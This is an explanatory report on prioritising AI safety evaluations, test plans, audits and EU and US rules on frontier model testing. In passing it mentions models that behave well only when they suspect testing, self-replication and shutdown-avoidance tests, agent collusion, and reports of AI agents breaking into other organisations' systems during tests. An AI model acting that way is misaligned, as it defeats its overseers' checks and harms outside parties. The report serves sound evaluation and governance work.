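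A safety framework lists severe risks and the ability thresholds at which the developer will add protections or stop. A developer that follows one tests each new model for those abilities and can start with whichever ability seems closest to its threshold.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying the decision a test will inform before designing the test. The designer then describes the threat, picks the ability that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and sets the level at which it becomes dangerous. In the paper's example, an official worries about software developers attacking the power plants or water systems where they work. Because these insiders already know the network, testing whether a model can help them move between machines unnoticed would be much more useful than testing whether it can research the target from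 outside. The paper also recommends that experts agree on the threshold in advance, because disputes about it are more damaging once the score is known.

Frameworks often leave these details open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what the frameworks of 12 companies contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the same 12 on 65 criteria according to how firm and detailed their commitments are. A framework can therefore do well in one comparison and badly in the other:

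| Element | Frameworks that include it, according to METR | SaferAI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 get 10% or less for thresholds stated in numbers |
| When and how often to test | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 get 10% or less for a regular schedule |
| Bringing out a model's full ability | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 get 0% for justifying their methods |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | no company gets more than 50% |

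Overall scores in the SaferAI study range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would score 54%. The low scores are partly due to a demanding standard, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The study also grades companies' promises rather than their actions. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Both comparisons use a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

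Vague thresholds make it hard to choose a test. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful, so nobody can tell which result would trigger action. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more precise. It requires a leap like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such a leap took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

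Even precise thresholds can be hard to test against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that testers can't test constantly, and sometimes can't carry out the whole harmful task for reasons of ethics or cost. Developers therefore use substitute tasks and set a safety buffer, a lower score that warns them before a model reaches the real threshold.

A larger objection is that thresholds cover only the risks a company has already chosen. In METR's comparison, 11 of the 12 frameworks cover biological weapons, six cover automated AI research and two cover manipulation. Testing only the risks listed in the frameworks would mostly add results for risks that already have some.

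SaferAI found that most companies don't explain why they leave risks out, and some of the explanations they do give are circular. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is measurable. Cohere leaves out autonomous AI, radiological and nuclear risks partly because the research methods are immature. These are fair reasons not to set a numerical threshold yet. But if every company reasons this way, a risk without a good test never gets a threshold, and developers have little reason to build the test.

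Thresholds are therefore useful for deciding which tests a developer should repeat for each model, but not very useful for choosing new ones.

### Asking experts to rank the risks

Experts can compare risks that no framework mentions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 risks in MIT's repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Experts rated the severity of the risks in their own field from 1 to 5. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

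| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

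These are the five risks with the highest severity, but only 0.05 points separate them, and the intervals for their estimated chance of catastrophe overlap. A developer can't use the ranking to decide whether to test for weapons or for false information first. The ranking doesn't rule out many risks either, because the experts gave all 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards.

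The ranking of risks also depends on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. Experts may have been influenced by news coverage, or they may have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

Ranking risks is different from ranking tests, though. Competition between companies is near the top, but it isn't a property of a model. Another category combines weapons with cyberattacks, so its rank doesn't show whether the next test should be about biological viruses or computer networks. The survey also didn't cover whether a test exists or whether its result would change what anyone does.

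Knowing when to use safeguards is worth more if they can greatly reduce a risk. The last column of the table gives some indication of how much they can. The experts expected safeguards to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half. But Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting estimates have more room to fall, so a larger drop isn't firm evidence that safeguards work better for them.

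Expert ratings are most useful as rough starting estimates for a calculation, together with their intervals.

### Learning from incidents

Researchers can base the next evaluation on a harm that has already happened, since it is known to be possible. They can search public collections such as the AI Incident Database for a recurring failure and build a test around it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records how AI agents failed as well as what harm they did. Its developers use the records as starting points for test scenarios and to check which kinds of failure an existing set of tests leaves out. Anthropic took the same approach when it simulated the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

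The number of incident reports is a poor guide to priority. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a database can't measure risk without figures for how widely people use a system and how often they report its failures. Suppose one product has 40 reported incidents in 10 million uses and another has 10 in 100,000. If people report the same share of each product's failures, the second fails 25 times as often per use, despite having a quarter as many reports.

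Reported incidents probably don't reflect how often different harms occur. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limits of research based on such incidents. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will make the news, while a model that gives worse advice to people with foreign names may go unnoticed for years. Testing for the most reported harms would therefore favour the most visible ones.

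Chen and colleagues borrow a partial remedy from public health, where officials must act on incomplete reports of disease. A panel of specialists combines incident data with its own knowledge and decides which of six phases a type of incident has reached. The researchers tried this on self-driving cars and deepfakes. A panel can consider whether reports are rising because the harm is spreading or because journalists have started to look for it, which a count alone can't show.

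Incident records are least useful for judging the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. A disaster with a 5% chance of occurring each year would still have a 77% chance of not occurring in five years, so a clean five-year record is only slightly reassuring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, but incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage.

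The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm. A good test can supply evidence before anyone gets hurt, but not if evaluators wait for an incident before they run it.

### Searching for failures nobody has listed

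Thresholds, expert rankings and incident records mostly concern dangers that someone has already described. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see how many go further. They sorted them with a matrix that asks whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
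|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | people watch for the risk and have evidence of how it arises | 170 |
| Known unknowns | people expect the risk but don't fully understand it | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | researchers have documented the problem, but safety testers overlook it | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | nobody has foreseen the risk | 2 |

81% of the benchmarks test for known problems with established methods, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. A typical overlooked problem is that models do worse on material unlike their training data. Engineers have studied this for years but seldom treat it as a safety risk.

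The two benchmarks in the last row show that an open search can work. In one, researchers had language models write many new tests and found unexpected behaviour, some of which got worse in larger models. In the other, researchers put several AI agents together and found that the agents copied each other.

The review also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) use a pass/fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. If one model produces an insult in 1% of its answers and another produces instructions for a nerve agent in 1%, both have a failure rate of 1%, so anyone deciding which problem to investigate next has to find out the severity elsewhere.

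Failure rates also don't account for how often people make the requests being tested. Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with request frequency and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

The benchmark count probably overstates the neglect of unknown risks, because most benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks and a lot of open-ended searching happens in red-teaming, which this review doesn't fully cover. But the frameworks don't suggest that companies do much of this searching systematically. No company in the SaferAI study scored above 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

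It is hard to decide how much searching is enough, because nobody can estimate the probability of a danger that nobody has thought of, and evaluators who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Publicity can also distort the choice of what to test. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that incentives already favour dramatic tests of what models can do, because frightening findings attract media attention. An open search that is not tied to a decision may be especially prone to this distortion.

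A reasonable compromise is to set aside a fixed share of the testing budget, perhaps 10 or 20%, for open searches. Evaluators can then weigh any risks they find against other risks when deciding how to spend the rest. No research shows what the right share is.

### Estimating the value of information

The value of information is how much a test is expected to reduce losses by changing a decision. If $L_0$ is the expected loss of the best decision without the test, $L_1$ the expected loss with it, and $c$ the test's cost, the value is

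$$V = L_0 - L_1 - c.$$

To find $L_1$, the decision-maker works out the best response to each possible result, then averages the losses, weighting each by how likely that result is. Statisticians use the same method to plan medical research. *Value of Information* (2017) calls $L_0 - L_1$ the "expected value of sample information".

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may be dangerous. A safeguard costs 20 and prevents all of the loss a dangerous model would cause. A test flags 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.9). This example ignores the cost of the test.

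The first example is a moderate harm with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Without a test, skipping the safeguard has an expected loss of 10, compared with 20 for using it, so the developer skips it and $L_0$ is 10.

With the test, the developer adds the safeguard only after a warning. Warnings occur in 17% of cases, 8% from dangerous models and 9% from false alarms, so the safeguard adds 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 to the expected loss. In another 2% of cases, the test misses a dangerous model, which adds 0.02 × 100 = 2. So $L_1$ is 5.4, and the test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6.

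The same steps give these values for other invented cases:

| Case | Probability | Loss | Sensitivity | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | 0.1 | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Rare disaster, good test | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Rare disaster, weak test | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Likely harm | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

Severity alone is not enough to rank the evaluations. The rare disaster is ten times as bad as the moderate harm, but the good test for it is worth only slightly more than the test for the moderate harm, and the weak test is worth much less.

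A weak test may be a reason to work on better methods first. Raising the sensitivity of the disaster test from 0.3 to 0.8 would add 4.9 to its value, which is more than the value of running the test for moderate harm. Experts seem to share this concern about methods. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research on AI reliability and security, and six of its ten highest-ranked approaches aim to improve tests of dangerous capabilities.

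A test that can't change a decision adds little. The likely harm has the highest expected loss, 50, but the developer would pay for the safeguard even without a test. The test can therefore help only if its result leads the developer to skip the safeguard. A reassuring result comes 55% of the time, but it still leaves an 18% chance of losing 100. That is an expected loss of 18, only slightly less than the safeguard's cost of 20. A much better test would be worth having, since a perfect one would save the cost of the safeguard half the time, making it worth 10.

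No real test of a risk can be worth more than a perfect test of the same risk. *Beyond expected values* (2023), on environmental decisions, recommends calculating the value of a perfect test even when the planned measurement will be far from perfect. A perfect test is worth 8 for the moderate harm and 9.8 for the rare disaster. If a proposed test costs more than a perfect test of the same risk is worth, the developer can reject it without estimating its accuracy.

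Costs can easily change which evaluations are worth running. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a speaker at a FAR.AI event estimates that thorough and timely evaluations may cost millions of dollars a year. If each unit in the table is a million dollars, a $2 million test would be worth running for the moderate harm but not for the likely one.

Timing also matters. The outside tests of GPT-5.5, for example, came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to use the model widely inside the company, but they could still affect its release.

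Chemical regulators face a similar problem, with thousands of substances to test and limited money. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares toxicity tests by delay as well as cost and accuracy. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares five hypothetical toxicity tests by the cost of each correct decision. In that comparison, making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more than making it five times less uncertain. Reducing uncertainty became about as important when regulators had to choose between several actions based on small differences in risk.

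Those examples are hypothetical, but the lesson probably applies to AI. For a simple decision like whether to add a filter, a rough test this week may be better than an excellent one after release.

### Several tests of the same risk

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) explains that the values of separate tests don't add up. In the moderate-harm example, a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise the total value only from 4.6 to 4.9. A warning from only one of the tests wouldn't justify the safeguard, and warnings from both are rare. So a developer that has run one good test may gain more by testing for something else, even if a second test looks valuable on its own.

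Two tests can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the rare disaster had a probability of 0.001, one warning from the good test wouldn't justify the safeguard, so that test alone would be worth nothing. Two such tests, if independent, would be worth about 0.4 together, because two warnings would justify the safeguard. A developer should therefore recalculate the values after each choice and consider some tests in pairs.

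### Why the numbers can mislead

The probabilities are guesses. Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of expert beliefs, not real-world frequencies. A company that wants to avoid an expensive test can also choose a low probability to justify skipping it.

The test's accuracy is often just as uncertain. Measuring sensitivity directly requires models already known to be dangerous, and there are few of those. Sensitivity may also vary with the level of danger being tested for, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) assumes, so a single figure like 0.8 is a simplification. If models behave well only when they suspect they are being tested, sensitivity is lower still, by an unknown amount.

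The method can still be useful when it relies on guesses, since people who choose a test without a calculation are guessing too. Writing the numbers down lets others challenge them, but a value of 5.9 looks more precise than it is.

There is also no agreed way to compare harms to different groups, such as a million deaths, the loss of free elections and years of unfair hiring, so anyone who puts them on one scale makes a moral choice. Saeri and colleagues admit that their own scale may equate harms that differ in severity, since "authoritarian lock-in" might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than with one million. Their scale also had no category for harm to AI systems, so they left AI welfare out of the main results. A developer that counts only its own losses may leave out harm to people who never use its products.

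The calculation averages losses by probability, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a 10% chance of losing 100. Someone who thinks society should do more to avoid an irreversible disaster than this average implies can assign that disaster a larger loss. The extra weight should be visible so that others can remove it.

Finally, evaluation results also help the public hold developers accountable. A test for likely harm may not change whether the developer adds a safeguard, but publishing the result would let customers compare products and let outsiders check the company's promises. Some of these benefits belong in the calculation, because customers and governments make decisions too. The others are a reason to publish even if no one expects the result to change a decision.

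*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) recommends that businesses try out an AI product only if the information is worth more than the trial costs or if there is a separate, stated reason to run it. Evaluators could similarly treat accountability as a separate reason to run a test, as long as they state that reason before choosing the test. Otherwise, they could use accountability to justify any test they already prefer.

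### A short ranking procedure

1. List the possible tests, including repeats of existing ones and projects to develop better methods. Set aside part of the budget for open searches.
2. For each test, name the decision, who makes it and when. If no result could change a decision, run the test only for a separate reason, such as accountability, and state that reason.
3. Write down a low, middle and high estimate of the probability, the loss, the cost of the safeguard and how much of the loss it would remove. Give the source of each estimate and say who would suffer the harm.
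4. Estimate the test's sensitivity, specificity, cost and duration.
5. Calculate the values from the middle estimates and rank the tests.
6. Change the assumptions, separately and then together, and see which parts of the order survive.
7. Choose a test, then recalculate before choosing the next.

The last column below shows what happens if the developer decides that the moderate harm deserves a little more weight:

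| Case | Original value | Probabilities halved | Safeguard costs 40 | Moderate harm's loss is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Rare disaster, good test | 5.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Rare disaster, weak test | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Likely harm | 1.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

A 20% change in one loss is enough to reverse the order of the test for moderate harm and the good test for the rare disaster, so the developer could reasonably choose whichever is cheaper or faster. The weak disaster test ranks below both in every column, so the developer can be fairly confident that they should improve it before running it.

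The test for likely harm moves from joint last to first if the probabilities are halved or the safeguard's cost is doubled. Either change makes the safeguard less clearly worth its cost, so the developer saves more by skipping it after a reassuring result. Before ranking this test, the developer should get a better estimate of the safeguard's cost. Its own engineers can probably produce one for less than the cost of a full evaluation.

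## What can developers, auditors and regulators do about a known gap?

The remedy for a missing result depends on which of the four kinds of gap it is.

| Kind of gap | Remedy | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure gap | Publish the result, or show it to someone who can check it | The developer; a regulator may be able to demand it |
| Testing gap | Run the test | The developer, or an outsider with enough access |
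| Detail gap | Add the missing information | Whoever ran the test |
| Method gap | Pay for research on a better test | Governments, industry funds or several developers together |

Outsiders usually can't tell a disclosure gap from a testing gap, so the first step is to ask the developer whether it tested this version of the model for this risk. A yes-or-no answer gives attackers almost no useful information. xAI's one-sentence admission about nuclear and radiological tests of Grok 4 was enough to show which kind of gap existed for that model.

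Detail gaps are the easiest to close. The missing information may be a single line, such as how many attempts the model had at each task, and developers can use the STREAM checklist to see which details readers need.

Work on method gaps is the hardest to fund, because one developer pays the full cost of a new test and its competitors can then use it for free. A shared fund avoids this problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists several rounds of grants from one such fund, the AI Safety Fund, most recently in December 2025.

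A fund also has to decide which methods to pay for. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum suggests matching specific threats to existing types of test. It divides a biological attack into six steps, from having the idea to making the damage worse after release. It lists three main methods: question sets, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and controlled studies with human participants. A funder could put the steps and methods in a table with 18 cells and mark the cells for which nobody has a usable test.

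### A test plan that lists what was left out

A developer can prevent much of the confusion about blanks by writing a test plan before it starts testing and publishing the plan with the model. The plan would list every risk the company considered, including those it didn't test for. Part of one for an invented model might look like this:

| Risk | Planned test | At release | Reason and next step | Who sees the result |
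|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology knowledge | Question set, safeguards off | Done | Repeat after further training | Everyone |
| Help for novices in a laboratory | Controlled trial | Not run | Last trial used the previous model; new trial starts in March | Everyone, in summary |
| Nuclear weapons | Probing by government specialists | Done | Questions are classified | Government; the public learns only that the test took place |
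| Self-replication | Copying weights, renting computers, avoiding shutdown | First step only | Test environment for the other steps isn't ready | Everyone |
| Bias in hiring advice | Three writing tasks | Not run | No time before release; results due in six weeks | Everyone |
| Collusion between agents | None | Not run | No usable method; company is helping to fund one | – |

The date of the plan matters because a developer that chooses what to report after seeing the results can leave out the bad ones. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a worrying result. The chance of at least one worrying result is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the company can drop a test without anyone knowing it was planned, readers may see nine good results and have no reason to ask about the tenth. A dated plan would show them that a test was missing.

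The reasons for skipping tests are useful too. Funders can use "no usable method" to decide where to spend money, while regulators can learn from "no time before release" that the company released the model before it finished checking. If the company relied on an earlier model's result, it should name that model and explain why the result still applies.

The plan should give the date when employees start using the model as well as the release date. Otherwise a test could count as "before release" even if the model had already been writing the company's code for two months.

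Companies can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by a fictional developer. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, but also on California's law and existing company policies. It has sections on outside assessors, the contents of model reports and when to update those reports. A list of untested risks would fit easily into the section on report contents.

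### How a coverage map sets the scope of an audit

An auditor checks a developer's claims from outside. If the developer sets the scope, it can steer the auditor towards its best work, so the auditor should start from a coverage map whose columns come from an independent list of risks. Each type of cell then calls for different work and different access:

| What the map shows | What the auditor does | Access needed |
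|---|---|---|
| A detailed result | Repeats a random sample of the tasks | The same version, settings and questions |
| A vague claim | Reads the full report and a sample of transcripts | Internal documents, under a confidentiality agreement |
| A blank | Finds out whether anyone ran a test | Records of test runs, and interviews with staff |
| A refusal score but no capability score | Tests what the model can do without safeguards | A version without filters or refusal training |
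| Nothing about internal use | Checks whether staff would notice misbehaviour | The company's live systems |

This also helps the auditor work out what a short engagement can cover. An auditor with four days and only the public version of a model could repeat some published tests but could not investigate the blanks, and should say so in its report.

An auditor can catch errors by repeating a random sample of a developer's results instead of all of them. If 5 of 100 published results are wrong and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 68%. If only one result is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. Auditors should therefore repeat the results that matter most for the release decision and add a random sample of the others.

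The final report should include the map, with every cell marked as checked, not checked or refused. Otherwise, a customer who reads that a model "passed an independent audit" may assume the auditor looked at every risk. A regulator can also use the refusals to decide what to ask for next.

### What the laws require in December 2026

Outsiders can ask for a result, but in some places the law now gives authorities a right to it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report on severe risks. The first three compare as follows:

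| | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of such models, with the same revenue limit |
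| What they must test | Systemic risks, using model evaluations | Catastrophic risks, using the methods in the company's own framework | Much the same as in California |
| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | The framework, and a report with each new model | The framework, and a report with each new model |
| What only the authority sees | The full Model Report and reports of serious incidents | Reports of incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of incidents, due within 72 hours |
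| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also requires developers to publish a risk assessment before or when they deploy a new model.

According to CSET, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to run model evaluations, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and intrusion. The Code of Practice gives them one way to do this. Under Commitment 7 of the Code (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), a company sends a Model Report to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The AI Office enforces these rules and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

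The Model Report goes further than most system cards. The company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and include its evaluation results, along with any reports by outside evaluators. It also has to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The company commits to publishing a summarised version only "as necessary".

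CSET writes that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This caveat matters because a company could complete every step of the Code with weak tests, and the AI Office would need to be free to object.

California's SB 53 has a different weakness in that it doesn't list the tests developers must run. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. But if its framework leaves out a test, the developer can usually leave it out too, so the law does more to close gaps in disclosure than gaps in testing.

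California law allows a developer to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Disclosing the removal is better than leaving information out without saying so, because readers know that a gap exists and what caused it.

The state laws could still change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed federal agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states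 keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still move faster.

### What these laws leave out

These laws will do little about missing results on social effects. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Unfair hiring advice given to a million people would not count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the EU's definition of systemic risk also misses large-scale discrimination.

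Energy use is a partial exception. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record each model's known or estimated energy consumption, but the AI Office gets that part of the record only on request. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing what they have recorded. Some of the missing environmental figures may therefore already exist, and the AI Office could request them.

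Agents built on someone else's model are another weak point. The safety chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. The company that trained the model must still consider how people will use it. But a company that adds a browser and a payment function to that model doesn't have to submit a Model Report to the AI Office simply for selling the agent.

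### Voluntary promises and China's framework

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Promising to hire an auditor doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will read the findings. The 2023 American commitments did include publishing results, but Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card. The new accord could still do some good if the companies let their auditors publish, because it covers Nvidia and the largest American developers.

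China's safety governance framework is also advisory, and creates no duties that depend on a model's capabilities. But China has binding rules on other risks. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator. Those assessments mostly cover the chatbot's output, such as banned political content or discrimination. Chinese officials may therefore hold many unpublished test results, but probably fewer on the risks that the EU's Code prioritizes.

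### Why some results should stay private

Publishing some test results would help an attacker. For example, reporting that a model gives dangerous advice about a certain virus when someone phrases the request in a certain way is close to publishing instructions. Reporting instead that the model was "high risk before safeguards and low risk after them" gives readers much of the information they need with little help to an attacker.

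The Frontier Model Forum uses this distinction to sort information from biology tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who should see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The question the test was meant to answer, the general method, the models tested, an example task, the main results, human scores and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers raised the model's ability |
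| 3 | Those who need it to guard against the danger, such as the developer or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

The example task in the first tier should leave out hazardous details, such as the name of the virus. Information can move to a wider audience later. For example, a developer might disclose a specific weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

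The tier can also depend on the result. If a test uncovers a weakness that people could exploit, the Forum advises against naming the model. This protects people from that weakness, but it also leaves a blank on the map, and attackers could use the blanks to choose which models to probe. Suppose that 10% of 100 models have a serious weakness, and developers test 80 of them. They publish results for the 72 models without a serious weakness and withhold the other eight. The map then has 28 blanks, made up of the eight withheld results and the 20 untested models, of which about two also have a serious weakness. So about 36% of the models with a blank have a serious weakness, compared with 10% of all models.

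Developers can avoid this by deciding before a test what they will publish, regardless of the result. For the most sensitive tests, they could publish the same sentence for every model: "We ran this test, and the government has the result." Readers would then not see reassuring results either. For less sensitive tests, a general risk level is probably safe to publish, and the Forum suggests that developers can share one even when a model has crossed a danger threshold.

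Experts disagree about parts of this scheme. Many of those consulted wanted developers to publish how they brought out a model's full ability, because a low score means little without that information. The Forum put these details in the second tier for lack of agreement, but said developers might publish the hours spent. Some experts also want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous. That seems right, since these results contain less dangerous information to withhold, and outsiders need the details to check that the testers tried hard enough.

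The Forum's members are AI companies, and some of its reasons for secrecy are commercial, since it lists proprietary tests alongside hazardous ones. A regulator should ask a company which reason applies, because a trade secret may be worth protecting from competitors, but revealing it wouldn't endanger the public. The Forum called the scheme preliminary in March 2025 and said it might change as models improved. Its list of publications showed no newer edition in September 2026.

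### How a regulator can see more than the public does

Developers can withhold hazardous results from the public and still show them to a regulator. In the EU, this works in several steps.

Developers of general-purpose models must file their documents with the European Commission through EU SEND, which keeps the files confidential. If the documents leave something out, the Commission can use *Article 91* to request the documents a company must keep and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. The AI Office may talk to the company before the Commission sends a formal request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

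If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means by which companies must give access and the protection of confidential information. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

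Outside scientists can also start this process. A panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, and a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to request documents and run evaluations. Most panel members work in academia, and all have signed confidentiality declarations.

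Suppose a coverage map has a blank for a model's ability to help novices in a laboratory. The AI Office could check the Model Report, find that the company had run a small trial, and request the transcripts. If the trial seemed too easy, experts could retest the model without safeguards. The Commission could then tell the public whether it had seen adequate evidence, without describing the virus or the test questions. The blank on the map would then be marked "seen by the regulator".

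Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not compel them to hand over documents or give access to a model until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

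### The Commission's requests since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. News reports often combined the two, so the figure of more than 30 isn't a count of the companies that had to answer questions about safety tests.

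The Commission didn't name the companies at first, but in October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. If the report is right, the voluntary documents evidently left a gap that only a formal demand could fill.

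In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had announced no finding that either company broke the law.

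The legal outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply while employees use a model before release, and results from that period would remain hard to get.

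A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than most safety evaluations cost.

The requests mostly help officials, and it isn't yet clear how well officials can check what they receive. Civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter that the toughest rules depend on companies' own declarations, Uuk reports. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself. The Commission has started on this. In September it was building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

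### Would more reporting become an exercise in ticking boxes?

Companies may fill in a form without making anything safer. Hacker and colleagues cite other scholars who call the EU's duties "risk theatre", meaning they give an appearance of control while the real risks remain uncertain. A long checklist can make this worse if staff spend their time completing it instead of investigating a strange result.

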